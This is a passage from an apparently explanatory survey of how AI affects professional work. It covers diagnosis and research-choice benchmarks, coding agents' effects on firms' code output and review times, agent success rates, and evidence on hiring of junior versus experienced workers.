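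The gap depends partly on what resources the doctors can use. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* describes an earlier version of the test, in which 21 generalists had no access to search engines, books or colleagues. They diagnosed 19.9% of the cases, while MAI-DxO diagnosed 85%. Allowing references in the newer study narrowed the gap from 65 percentage points to 47. A hospital would also normally send such unusual cases to specialists, and the study didn't include specialist teams.

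Even so, a lead of 33 points on ordinary emergency cases is hard to explain by the rules alone. *A Harvard study just found AI can now out-diagnose physicians* (Angelo, 2026) reports that o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024, did better than doctors at emergency diagnosis in another study, led by researchers from Harvard's medical school and Beth Israel Deaconess, a Boston hospital. We can no longer safely assume that gathering and interpreting evidence will stay with people because machines can't do it.

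However, MAI-DxO only had to find the one expected answer to each simulated case, not decide what the diagnosis was for. A real patient may not want an invasive test if the result wouldn't change the treatment. The benchmark did estimate the cost of the tests, and a cheaper version of MAI-DxO still scored 81%, but somebody at Microsoft had to choose how much accuracy to give up for a lower cost. As with the 5% rule for contract clauses, a person can make that judgement once and software can then apply it to every patient.

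Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel in which patients will interact with MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with those physicians make independently. The study will show whether the system works outside a simulation, but not whether a physician who uses MAI-DxO does better than MAI-DxO alone.

### AI that chooses experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) came closest to testing the decision role by itself. It split AI research between a "Researcher", who chose experiments and interpreted the results, and a "Coder", which ran the experiments. The Coder was always the same AI agent and wasn't told whether the Researcher was a person or a model, so differences in the results came from the Researcher's decisions rather than from programming skill.

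The test has eight research problems, such as choosing the data for training a language model. Each researcher could use one powerful chip for 40 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and paid them to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. At least two experts tried each problem, and the best attempt at each became the standard for the models.

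The main measure is the computing time the best expert needs to reach a given score, divided by the time a model needs to reach the same score. If the expert takes 40 hours and the model takes 20, the ratio is 2. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 had a ratio of 2.3, with a margin of error from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt by the model cost $282 on average, and an attempt by an expert cost $9,123, including salary.

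This is the clearest result so far in favour of the substitution view. The model chose what to try next, assigned the work to another agent and decided whether the result was good enough to keep, all more efficiently than the best specialist on each problem. The experiment also gives little support to the bundling view. A single agent that did both the deciding and the coding performed about as well as a separate Researcher and Coder, though separating the roles nearly doubled the cost of using AI, from $101 to $190 a run.

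After each experiment, the models could see a reliable score for their solution, an advantage that people in most professions don't have. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of the problems, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four problems, the drop could be due to chance. The experts never tried this harder version and might also have done worse on it.

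People were better than the models at judging whether a result was meaningful. The best experts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any later improvement smaller than that. Another Anthropic model, Fable 5.1, rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. But people were no more original than the models. Jaffe and Sherburn found no truly new component in any of the experts' solutions or the 540 model solutions they classified.

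Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems, so the models did not have to recognise which ones were worth solving. In the judgement view's terms, the test covers only one part of opportunity judgement, spotting what to try next on a given problem. It hardly tests payoff judgement, because the scoring method already fixed what each result was worth. *rTaste* (2026) tests an earlier step by having agents read a paper and choose what to investigate next. It cites evidence that agents' ideas tend to stay close to the literature they start from. The experts in *TasteVal* couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret results, so we don't know whether an expert working with Opus 5.5 would do better than the model alone.

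### Who set the goal and who could overrule the AI

The experiments gave people and machines very different parts of the decision role:

| Experiment | Who set the goal | Who had the final say | Who would suffer from a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business problem in Argentina | Researchers | Participant | Participant, through lower pay |
| Kenyan entrepreneurs | Entrepreneur | Entrepreneur | Entrepreneur |
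| Diagnosis with GPT-4 | Researchers | Physician | Nobody |
| Swedish mammography trial | Screening programme | Radiologists | Patient |
| Diabetic eye screening | Developers and regulator | AI | Patient |
| MAI-DxO | Benchmark's designers | AI | Nobody |
| Choosing AI experiments | Benchmark's designers | AI | Nobody |

In all three cases where AI made the final decision, people had already written down what counted as success. Only the entrepreneurs set their own goals, and in their experiment the results depended most on who was using the AI. This gives some support to the judgement view, but it is one experiment with older technology.

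Legal liability is almost absent from these experiments. Sánchez notes that an identified, licensed clinician answers for an unassisted diagnosis, while responsibility for an AI's diagnosis is spread among the developer, the hospital and the user. Nobody could sue a participant in Noy and Zhang's experiment over a badly edited memo. A lawyer who has to sign a brief would probably spend more than three minutes checking it, so the experiments may understate what people contribute when they are responsible for the result. But liability could also make people reject good advice from an AI. A doctor may find it easier to defend a mistake made by following normal practice than one made by trusting the AI.

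### What would settle the dispute

A decisive trial would randomly assign real cases to a professional alone, an AI alone, or a professional who directs the same AI and can overrule it. Researchers would track what happened to the patients or clients instead of checking answers against a key. They would also need to present the AI's advice in different ways, since a poor result might come from the presentation rather than the professional's judgement.

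One such trial wouldn't be enough to tell the two views apart. Both could explain a professional improving on today's AI, because Restrepo also expects people to be valuable in the last tasks that machines can't do. Researchers would have to repeat the trial with better models to see whether the professional's advantage over the AI alone lasts or grows, especially for people with good judgement, as it should on the judgement view, or shrinks towards zero, as it should on the substitution view.

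The advantage also has to be worth paying for. If a reviewer prevents two mistakes in every 100 cases and each would have cost $10,000, her work is worth $200 a case. An employer who pays her more than that per case would save money by accepting the mistakes.

Most importantly, some cases should start without a clear goal. For example, a client might ask a consultant for a report on prices when the real problem is with suppliers. In one group, the consultant would interview the client and then direct the AI. In the other, the AI would conduct the interview and choose the question itself. If clients did just as well with the AI alone, the judgement view would no longer hold for choosing the question, a part of the decision role that these experiments have hardly tested. If consultants kept finding better questions through several generations of AI, it would be much harder to argue that deciding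 is work like any other.

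## Software development: faster coding and slower review

In most of these experiments, researchers chose the problem and people worked on it once. Software firms provide evidence from ordinary work, because their systems record who requested, wrote and checked each change, and when it was finished. Programmers were also among the first professionals to use AI widely. If cheaper execution makes decisions more valuable, or if machines are taking over the decisions too, the effects should show up early in software.

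### From request to release

A software team first describes the change it wants, such as a new payment option, in an entry called an *issue*, and agrees on what the change has to do. Someone assigns the issue to a developer, who writes the code and saves her progress in *commits*, small bundles of related changes. When she has finished, she submits a *pull request* to ask colleagues to check the work. They may ask for corrections before merging it into the main version of the software. From time to time, the team packages the merged changes into a *release* for users.

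| Step | Role |
|---|---|
| Agreeing on what to build | Decision role (choosing) |
| Giving the issue to a person or an AI agent | Decision role (assigning) |
| Writing code and submitting a pull request | Mostly execution, with some design choices |
| Reviewing and merging | Decision role (accepting or rejecting) |
| Releasing | Both, since someone decides what goes out and someone packages it |

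Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, distinguish three generations of AI tools. Autocomplete, which spread after GitHub launched its Copilot assistant in 2022, suggests code as the developer types. Interactive agents, which appeared in early 2025, write and edit several files while the developer watches. Autonomous agents take an assigned issue, work on it alone and return a pull request. The developer may then do none of the execution before review, but people usually still write the issue and decide whether to merge the result.

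### What happened at 700 firms

The most detailed evidence on whole firms comes from *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026), by the Harvard economists Chen and Stratton. The August version covers about 300 million work events at roughly 700 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. The data come from Jellyfish, whose software helps companies track their engineering teams' work, and include code, issues, meetings and the use of AI tools.

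The firms adopted AI at different times, so researchers can compare those that already had it with those that didn't yet. Suppose two firms each produce 100 pull requests a month. One adopts agents in March and reaches 130 by June. The other, which doesn't adopt them until September, reaches 107 by June. Researchers would attribute the difference of 23 to the agents.

The comparison works only if the early adopter would otherwise have grown like the late one. Chen and Stratton argue, plausibly, that adoption dates depend largely on how long a firm takes over security checks, legal approval and small trials, which has little to do with how fast it is growing. But if a firm tightened its approval rules or reorganised its teams when it adopted agents, the comparison would count the effects of those changes as effects of AI.

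Agents raised lines of code by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. The older assistants had raised lines of code by 12%, commits by 9% and pull requests by 5%, but only the effect on commits was statistically significant.

Much less of the extra work reached users. Chen and Stratton counted resolved issues, which close once the code is running in the product, and completed *epics*, which are whole features or projects. Both rose slightly after firms adopted agents, but the increases were small enough to be due to chance. The confidence interval, which is the range of effects compatible with the data, has an upper end of 12%. Finished work could therefore have grown by a tenth, but it is very unlikely to have grown by 30%, as the code did. The issues don't seem to have become bigger either, since the time an engineer would need for an average issue, as predicted by a statistical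 model, didn't change.

Much of the difference arose in review. *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code*, an article on the study in the French technology press, reports that review times rose by 49% and that requests for revisions nearly doubled. The average pull request contained only about 6% more code (1.30 / 1.23), so longer submissions explain little of the delay. Chen and Stratton's explanation is that AI can change the quality of the code as well as the amount. In the O-ring model, handing one task to AI lets a worker do the others better, but here handing over coding made review harder.

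### What the employment figures rule out

Chen and Stratton found no significant change in employment. For agents, their estimates rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in a firm's total employment or more than 13.8% in its number of engineers.

Chen and Stratton's range for engineers is wide enough to include the losses that the task view would predict. Dubach cites an analysis by the consultancy Bain that found writing and testing code takes up 25% to 35% of software development. If this work takes a third of engineers' time and they write the same amount of code 30% faster, they save 23% of that third, or about 8% of their working time. A firm could cut 8% of its engineers and still be well within the range. If engineers made up a quarter of its staff, total employment would fall by 2%, which is also within the range. The study is therefore good evidence against mass dismissals at these firms,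 but not against job losses in proportion to the time saved. It also doesn't cover the whole country. Crane and Soto (2026), in *AI and Coder Employment*, found that the number of coders nationally has grown much more slowly since ChatGPT's release.

### The November revision

Chen and Stratton revised the paper in November, with data from 655 firms up to August 2026. Woodruff (2026) summarises the new results in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*. Agents now raise lines of code by 44%, pull requests by 35.7% and resolved issues by 13.7%, though Chen and Stratton call the last increase borderline.

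This estimate exceeds the August version's upper limit of 12%, so the finding that agents produce more code but no more software may already be out of date. Better agents could explain the difference, or firms may have learned to use them. The set of firms also changed, which makes the two versions hard to compare. In both versions, though, most of the extra code does not turn into extra finished work.

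Review remains slow in the new data, with the time from submitting a pull request to getting it approved rising by 56.1%. Changes wait 59.9% longer for a reviewer to start, and the review takes 58.5% longer. Firms have responded by shifting labour from coding to review. Chen and Stratton estimate that coding labour fell by 22.7% and review labour rose by 43.4%. An engineer who used to spend ten hours a week coding and five reviewing would now spend about 7.7 hours coding and 7.2 reviewing.

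Slow review may not be the only reason output lags behind coding. In a post on a preliminary version of the study, Jellyfish suggests engineers may use the time they save for extra testing or tidying up old code, neither of which shows up as new features. Firms may also have used AI for low-risk work such as fixing old bugs. These explanations fit the flat output in the early data, but not the longer waits for approval.

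### When checking takes twice as long

In the ten-hour job, an AI that does the drafting removes six hours of a consultant's work. If its drafts take four hours to check instead of two, the net saving is four hours. Each report then needs six hours of work: one to specify and assign it, four to check it and one with the client. If demand is unchanged, a firm that had ten consultants needs six, rather than the four it would need if checking still took two hours.

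The result is worse for the firm if only expensive people can check. Take the senior on $200 an hour and the junior on $50. When the junior drafts, a report costs

4 × $200 + 6 × $50 = $1,100

With a free draft that takes twice as long to check, it costs

6 × $200 = $1,200

Each report would cost the firm more with a free AI draft than with a draft the junior was paid to write. The senior could handle fewer than seven reports in a 40-hour week, down from ten. A firm in this position should keep the junior until AI drafts get better, or find someone cheaper who can check them.

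Software firms are not in that position on average, because the November estimates imply a smaller rise in checking once we allow for the 13.7% more finished work. Applied to the ten-hour job, they would reduce drafting from six hours per report to about 4.1 (6 × 0.773 / 1.137) and raise checking from two hours to about 2.5 (2 × 1.434 / 1.137). With the other two hours unchanged, each report would take 8.6 hours. The saving of 1.4 hours is much less than one would expect from watching an agent write code in minutes.

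Finding more reviewers isn't easy. Woodruff reports that the reviewer already knew the code in 82.8% of reviews, compared with the 17.2% expected if firms chose reviewers at random. An engineer with little code left to write can't simply review the work of a team whose software she has never seen.

A moderate increase in work can also make waits much longer. Suppose a reviewer can handle ten changes a week, and changes arrive irregularly and take varying amounts of time to check. If eight arrive in an average week, the standard formula for a simple queue puts the average time for waiting and review at half a week. If nine arrive, it is a full week. *Queue & AI* (2026) similarly argues that faster code generation can slow down the whole workflow by moving the bottleneck to verification.

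*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) also reports longer reviews, citing 2025 data on more than 10,000 developers from Faros AI, a company that sells engineering analytics. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests and completed 21% more tasks, but their reviews took 91% longer. Unlike at Chen and Stratton's firms, their pull requests also became much larger, by 154%, so the volume of code may affect review time more in some firms than in others.

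### Studies of individual developers

Demirer and colleagues put the productivity gain from autocomplete tools in early field experiments at roughly 26%. But a randomised trial in 2025 found that experienced developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, although Dubach notes that they believed it had made them faster.

That trial is now mainly of historical interest. METR (2026), the research organisation that ran it, started a new experiment with later tools but considers the results unreliable. More and more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. If those who gain most from AI stay away, the measured gain is too low. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it couldn't reliably measure how long each task took when developers ran several agents at once. Its best guess is that developers in early 2026 gained more from AI than those in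 the first trial.

Observational studies of agents are more positive. Demirer and colleagues cite Suproteem Sarkar's work among studies that found gains of 35% to 40%. In their own study, they followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the platform where many teams store their code. They matched each person who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, when fewer people had AI. Adopting all three generations of tools had these effects:

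| Measure | Level compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

These increases are far larger than Chen and Stratton's, partly because a firm that adopts a tool still has many engineers who rarely use it. People may also adopt a tool just before starting a big project, and matching on past activity can't fully correct for this. But the pattern is similar, with large effects on code and small effects on final output.

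Demirer and colleagues interpret the shrinking numbers with a weak-link model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with new effort, mostly human. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, so extra code is a poor substitute for the effort of reviewing and assembling it. If code initially carries half the weight in the next stage, then at that elasticity doubling the code raises the stage's output by 21%, and an unlimited supply would raise it by only 26%. Doubling the code therefore achieves about four-fifths of the possible gain, and further increases in coding speed add little unless something else changes.

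The model assumes that AI output is useless until a person has reviewed it, except in the limiting case where no review is needed, so it can't show that people must do the reviewing. Counting releases may also understate the gain, because a team can put more into each release instead of releasing more often.

Data on users suggest that this understatement isn't hiding a boom in useful software. Demirer and colleagues looked at four marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, sharply in some places, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not, and a larger share of apps fail to attract even a modest audience. The apps may be poor, or users may need time to discover them. Either way, easier coding has so far done little for developers who can't tell what people want, as the judgement view would predict. The marketplaces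 don't cover software that companies write for their own use, which someone has usually asked for.

### From writing to directing

Agents now write a large share of first drafts of code. According to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), agents started 17% of pull requests on GitHub in March 2026 and more than 40% in September. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 10% of people who use Codex, OpenAI's agent, manage three or more agents at once at some point each week. The share of individual users who delegated at least one task that would take an experienced person over eight hours grew nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026.

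But developers don't seem to have switched to different kinds of assignments. In a post based on 17 million issues, *Does AI Assistance Mean Engineers Are Doing Less Coding Work?*, Chen and Stratton answer "Maybe Not". Together with the shift in labour from coding to review, this suggests that developers still work on much the same issues but write less of each solution and check more. A director of engineering for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, described a similar change in June 2026. According to O'Reilly, she said that writing code rarely slows her team down any more and that verification, review and security have become the bottlenecks.

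The extra checking appears to help. Woodruff reports no significant change in bugs per developer at the firms in the November data, even though there was more code and more of it needed correction. He adds that firms that pay for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most, and that bug counts are a poor measure of serious outages. Faros AI, however, found 9% more bugs, and *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) cites a 2025 study by the research programme DORA in which teams that used AI delivered more but had less stable software.

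As in the medical trials, there is no comparison group in which AI's work is released unchecked, so it is unclear whether reviewers are catching serious mistakes or asking for small changes that users would never notice. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025), 45% of developers' revisions to agents' pull requests fixed bugs and 22% concerned style, with some revisions serving more than one purpose. People accepted 55% of agents' pull requests without revision, close to the 59% for human ones. The study covered open-source projects and older agents, but the results suggest that at least some of the reviewers' work is necessary.

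### What agents finish alone

In November 2026 OpenAI published estimates of how often its agents complete the company's own research tasks without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users.

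An agent with a 46% success rate saves less than 46% of the work, because someone has to find out which attempts failed. Suppose a researcher has 100 tasks that would each take her three hours. She gives them all to an agent, spends half an hour checking each result, and does the 54 failures herself. That takes 50 + 162 = 212 hours instead of 300, a saving of 29%. If checking each result took an hour and a half, the total would be 312 hours, longer than doing all the tasks herself. She saves time only if checking a result takes less than 46% as long as doing the task. At March's success rate of 23%, half an hour of checking per result would have saved her only 6%.

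Passing a test is also easier than producing work that a team would accept. FrontierCode 2.0, a benchmark that Cognition launched in October 2026, measures whether a project's maintainer would merge the agent's change. In Anthropic's comparison the following month, its own Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest, at 49.1%. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) tested agents on ten tasks from companies' private code, such as billing and tax calculations. The agents couldn't have seen the solutions online, and the best one, which used Fable 5.1, solved 38.8%.

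Agents do much worse when they also have to find out the requirements. Faisal (2026), in *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%*, describes SWE-CoWork, a simulated software company with 101 assignments. In each assignment, 26 simulated colleagues hold different and sometimes conflicting parts of the requirements. The two leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, passed about 63% of the tests that check whether a change fixes the problem, but fully completed fewer than 8% of the assignments. The agents seem weak at the first step of the process, agreeing on what to build. The simulation doesn't show how many assignments a human newcomer would have completed.

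### Whether deciding and delivering will stay slow

Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, describe software development and much other knowledge work as a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich". They argue that AI compresses the execute layer, but that better models won't be enough to automate the decide and deliver layers. They repeat an observation that executives overrate AI because they can build a prototype quickly and don't see the 90% of the work that turns it into a product.

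Their case rests on software being the profession where AI has advanced furthest and faces few regulatory barriers. If AI hasn't caused mass layoffs of software engineers, they reason, most other professions should be safer still. They attribute the layoffs that companies have blamed on AI to other causes. This inference from software to other professions is doubtful because employment also depends on demand. Companies have long lists of software they would like if it were cheaper, but few want to file more tax returns. Accountants could therefore lose their jobs to AI even if it does a smaller share of their work than coding agents do of engineers' work.

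The evidence from firms supports their description of the present, at least for delivering software. There is less evidence about deciding what to build, which neither Chen and Stratton nor Demirer and colleagues measured directly.

Their prediction is harder to defend, and automated review is a good test of it. Code review requires judgement and comes between execution and delivery, but firms have strong reasons to automate it. Woodruff reports that 79.1% of the firms in the November data have AI review tools. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* reports that an agent takes part in more than one in five reviews on GitHub. But people still do most of the reviewing at the firms Chen and Stratton studied, and changes now wait longer for approval.

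Review may be slow for the same reason that coding used to be, which is that the tools aren't good enough yet. If so, better models should speed it up. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that Demirer and colleagues expect AI to ease the bottlenecks as it improves.

Or firms may want a person to approve the code no matter how good the tools become. An engineer at one of the firms told Chen and Stratton that the company began requiring senior approval for all AI-generated code after such code caused outages. This is closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind, because a rule about who approves code doesn't disappear when a new model comes out. But a company that made the rule because of outages could drop it once the outages stopped.

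Some developers already merge agents' code without a separate reviewer. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) examined 268 merged pull requests by agents in significant public projects and found a human reviewer for only 44%. Nearly all pull requests from some agents, including Cursor's, had a human reviewer, but most from OpenAI's Codex did not. The sample is small, and the person who gave the agent its task may have read the code before it was merged. Still, it shows that teams can choose whether to require human review.

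In Chen and Stratton's simulations, as Woodruff reports them, output rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off if review continues at its current pace, but rises by 341.4% if review speeds up as fast as coding. This gap makes good reviewers very valuable, as the judgement view predicts. It also gives firms a large incentive to automate review, consistent with Restrepo's argument about bottlenecks in general.

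Firms may also automate review before machines can do it well. Woodruff points out that a team can shorten approval times by making changes easier to understand or by letting one model approve another's work. A manager's dashboard shows faster approvals in both cases, and the difference may emerge only months later, when something breaks. To test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, researchers would have to follow firms that drop human approval and firms that keep it, and compare their outages, repair costs and finished work.

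## Employment of junior and experienced staff

Total employment at the software firms in Chen and Stratton's study did not change measurably after coding agents arrived. But a firm can employ as many people as before while hiring fewer beginners, who usually do more of the execution than their senior colleagues. Payroll records, surveys and job advertisements help show whether employers across the economy have started doing this.

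### What each view predicts

| View | Junior staff in exposed occupations | Experienced staff in exposed occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Less work if AI takes over their tasks, unless cheaper output attracts enough new business | Little direct loss, and more work if output grows |
| Bundling | Less work if the firm had already split their tasks from the senior's; competition from newcomers if AI does the hardest task | Protected as long as their tasks are costly to separate |
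| Judgement | Gains for those who judge well, losses for those paid mainly to execute | More demand and higher pay for good decision-makers |
| Hierarchy | Lower pay if basic AI can work alone, higher pay if it can only advise | Higher pay if basic AI can work alone, lower pay if it can only advise |
| Substitution | Losses as AI takes over execution | Possible gains at first, then losses once AI can decide too |

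The task view's prediction is clearest in the model in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025), where juniors do the simpler tasks and seniors the harder ones. AI takes over some of the juniors' tasks and speeds up the rest. If tasks complement each other, the firm then needs fewer hours from juniors. But AI also helps juniors more than seniors, so juniors can take over some senior work.

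Suppose a team needs 100 hours of junior work a week. AI does 30 of those hours by itself and makes the juniors 20% faster at the other 70, which now take 58. If the team's output doesn't grow, the juniors need to take on 42 hours of work that senior staff used to do to stay as busy as before.

All five views can explain a fall in junior employment while senior employment holds steady. They differ more over pay, which juniors lose out and what kind of AI is responsible, so employment figures alone are a weak test of which view is right.

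### How researchers label the use of AI

Because payroll records don't show how people use AI, researchers mostly rely on the Anthropic Economic Index, which matches conversations with Claude to the official US list of occupational tasks. Claude then classifies each conversation as "automative" (AI substitutes for the person), "augmentative" (AI complements the person) or neither. An occupation counts as highly automating if a large share of the conversations about its tasks are labeled automative.

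Suppose the consultant from the ten-hour job asks Claude to write her whole report. The conversation would probably count as automating, even though she chose and assigned the work and will spend two hours checking the draft after the conversation ends. If she instead works through the report with Claude paragraph by paragraph, the conversation would probably count as augmenting, even if a junior used to do the drafting and she no longer needs one. The labels describe how one person uses AI for one task, but not who used to do that task or who accepts the result. They are therefore evidence about execution, but provide very little evidence about the decision role.

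The labels are also mixed up with how much people use AI. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), the average occupation in the least automating group accounts for 0.05% of Claude conversations, compared with 0.73% in the most automating group. A simple comparison of the two groups would therefore partly compare light users with heavy users. To address this, the paper estimates the effects of automating use, augmenting use and total use together.

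### Young workers in American payroll records

Brynjolfsson and colleagues use records from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with more than 26 million American workers. Their main sample follows between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees at the same set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They rank occupations by Eloundou and colleagues' exposure scores and divide them into five groups.

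Their best-known result is that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. Of every 100 workers of that age in November 2022, 57 were in the two most exposed groups of occupations and 43 were in the other three. By June 2026, the 57 had fallen to 51 and the 43 had risen to 47. If employment in the exposed groups had grown as fast as in the others, the 57 would have become 63, and 51 is 19% below that.

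Total employment of young workers fell only from 100 to 98, so most of the 19% gap does not come from fewer young people working. Someone who takes a less exposed job because she can't find an exposed one is counted twice in the gap, since she lowers employment in exposed jobs and raises it in less exposed ones. Still, total employment in the sample rose by about 6% over the same period, so young workers did fall behind.

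In the two most exposed groups of occupations, employment of experienced workers aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10%. The gap for young workers was 15% in the first measurement, which used data up to July 2025, and it has widened steadily since.

The change came from firms hiring fewer young people into the most exposed occupations. Young people already in those occupations became less likely to leave or lose their jobs after 2022, by at least as much as those in the least exposed occupations. Base pay changed little with age or exposure. This doesn't support the judgement view's prediction that experienced people who decide well will earn more, but it isn't strong evidence against it, because the records leave out bonuses, commissions and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs.

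In occupations whose use of AI was one standard deviation more automating by Anthropic's labels, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew by about 10 percentage points less, or 8 points less with newer data on AI use. The effect shrinks with age and is close to zero for people over 40. Augmenting use had no clear effect on the youngest workers, but it was associated with about 2 points more growth for people aged 41 to 49.

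A junior and a senior programmer share an occupation and therefore a label, so the label alone can't explain why they fared differently. One explanation is that they do different tasks. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that people use AI more to automate the tasks typical of junior occupations and more to augment those typical of senior ones. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge people can learn from books and complements knowledge they gain from practice. Employment of experienced workers did grow faster in occupations that depend more on practice, even after allowing for education.

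### Education, earlier trends and national surveys

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap. Their biggest difficulty is separating the effect of AI from anything else that happened to graduates, because graduates make up no more than 35% of workers in any of the least exposed occupations. In the sample of firms they can follow back to 2018, employment of young workers grew by 18 percentage points less in the most exposed group than in the least exposed. Once they allow for the share of graduates in each occupation, the difference falls to 9 points. In the main sample it falls from 19 points to 6, and the remaining 6 could be due to chance.

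The smaller figures, which allow for education, are more accurate if graduates struggled for reasons other than AI, such as poor schooling during the pandemic. If AI mainly replaces what graduates learn at university, allowing for education removes part of AI's effect, so the larger figures are more accurate. The economists treat the figures as the two ends of a range. Education can't be the whole explanation, because even among occupations with few graduates, employment fell in the jobs most exposed to AI and grew in the least exposed.

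The trend also began before ChatGPT. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations rose by 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–19 and mid-2020, because office workers could work from home during the pandemic. It has since fallen by 30 points, to 17 points below its 2018–19 level. It was already back at that level by November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, so a return to normal would explain the fall up to then but not the fall since.

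National surveys show a much smaller gap. Between 2022 and 2024, it was 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and a gap that small could be due to chance. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, with gaps of 23 and 21 points. They disagree about education, health and public administration. In the ADP data, young people's employment in those sectors grew more slowly in exposed jobs than in other jobs, while in the survey it grew much faster. A change in how the Census Bureau weights its respondents may explain part of this. The 19% is therefore probably a fair guide to large private firms that employ office workers, but too high for the whole economy.

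Government payroll data give some support to the general pattern. In the Census Bureau paper *You're (not) Hired*, Tucker (2026) found that more exposed industries employed and hired fewer early-career workers in most sectors. The timing suggests an immediate effect on hiring after ChatGPT's release, but some of Tucker's estimates show trends shifting around the start of the pandemic.

ADP's sample contains few very small firms, so it could miss young people who now work for start-ups. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) cites research that found about 20% more start-ups in industries more exposed to AI. But in official data up to early 2026, newly opened workplaces in those industries had not added more jobs than new workplaces in comparable industries. Existing workplaces had not lost more jobs either, which fits the ADP finding that total employment held up.

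### Interest rates and remote work

The economists Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet think interest rates may explain much of what people blame on AI. The Federal Reserve started raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. Higher rates make it more expensive for firms to expand, and when firms stop expanding, people looking for their first job suffer most. According to Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*, they found that job postings began to fall in 2022, before ChatGPT. The Economist reports that they also found postings for senior jobs fell as sharply as those for junior ones, which would be surprising if AI were mainly replacing beginners.

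Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this explanation with estimates of how strongly each occupation reacts to interest rates. The occupations that react most, such as construction, tend to have little exposure to AI, and allowing for interest rates left the 18-point gap almost unchanged. But the estimates come from rate changes before 2020 that mainly affected the production of goods, so they may not show how the 2022 increases affected office work. The timing is stronger evidence against the explanation, because the gap kept growing after rates had stopped rising and begun to fall. Interest rates may well explain the general fall in postings in 2022, but they are a poor explanation for a gap between young and experienced workers that was still widening in 2026.

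Remote work is harder to rule out as an explanation. A manager may be less willing to hire a beginner if nobody will be in the office to train her, and many jobs that people can do from home are also exposed to AI. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that the link between AI exposure and junior hiring became much weaker once they accounted for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed their method as closely as they could with payroll data and still found a link with AI. The results could differ because Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job postings, or because they defined juniors by role rather than age. Gaines (2026) reports in *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* that researchers at the New York Fed also point to remote work.

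### Firms that adopted AI

Several economists have compared firms that adopted AI with firms that didn't, because studies of whole occupations can't show whether the firms that stopped hiring were the ones using AI.

The most convincing comparison is in Raymond and Dillon's *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026), which studies GitHub Copilot at 5,414 multinational firms that employ 38% of American programmers. Early adopters were already hiring more people before Copilot's launch, so simply comparing them with other firms would be misleading. But firms review their software purchases on schedules fixed in advance, which gave some a reason to adopt Copilot earlier that was unrelated to their hiring plans. Raymond and Dillon used these differences in timing to estimate Copilot's effect. A year after these firms adopted it, they were hiring 29% fewer technical staff per quarter. The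 drop was mostly in the junior jobs that involve the most coding. Demand shifted towards experienced people and roles that combine some coding with broader design work, as the bundling view predicts.

Copilot had no measurable effect on departures or on the total number of technical staff. A firm with 100 technical staff that usually hires four a quarter would hire 1.2 fewer each quarter, or about five fewer a year. That is a serious loss for people looking for a first job, but it is hard to detect in the firm's total employment.

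The result fits poorly with the hierarchy view, because Copilot started out as autocomplete, which only advises. But its predictions are about pay rather than hiring, and the juniors who already had jobs may have benefited.

Hosseini and Lichtinger looked at a wider range of firms, using online résumés and job postings from more than 280,000 American companies up to 2025. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work. By March 2025, 3.7% of the firms were adopters, and they employed about 16% of the workers. Starting in early 2023, junior employment at these firms fell by about 9% relative to other firms within six quarters, mainly because hiring slowed. Senior employment had been growing faster at adopters than at other firms since 2015, and that trend didn't change.

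They also tested the steps in their model. AI-exposed tasks disappeared from the adopters' junior job postings, which fits the displacement effect, but senior tasks did not noticeably move into those postings. In the earlier example, this corresponds to juniors losing 42 hours of work and gaining almost none in return.

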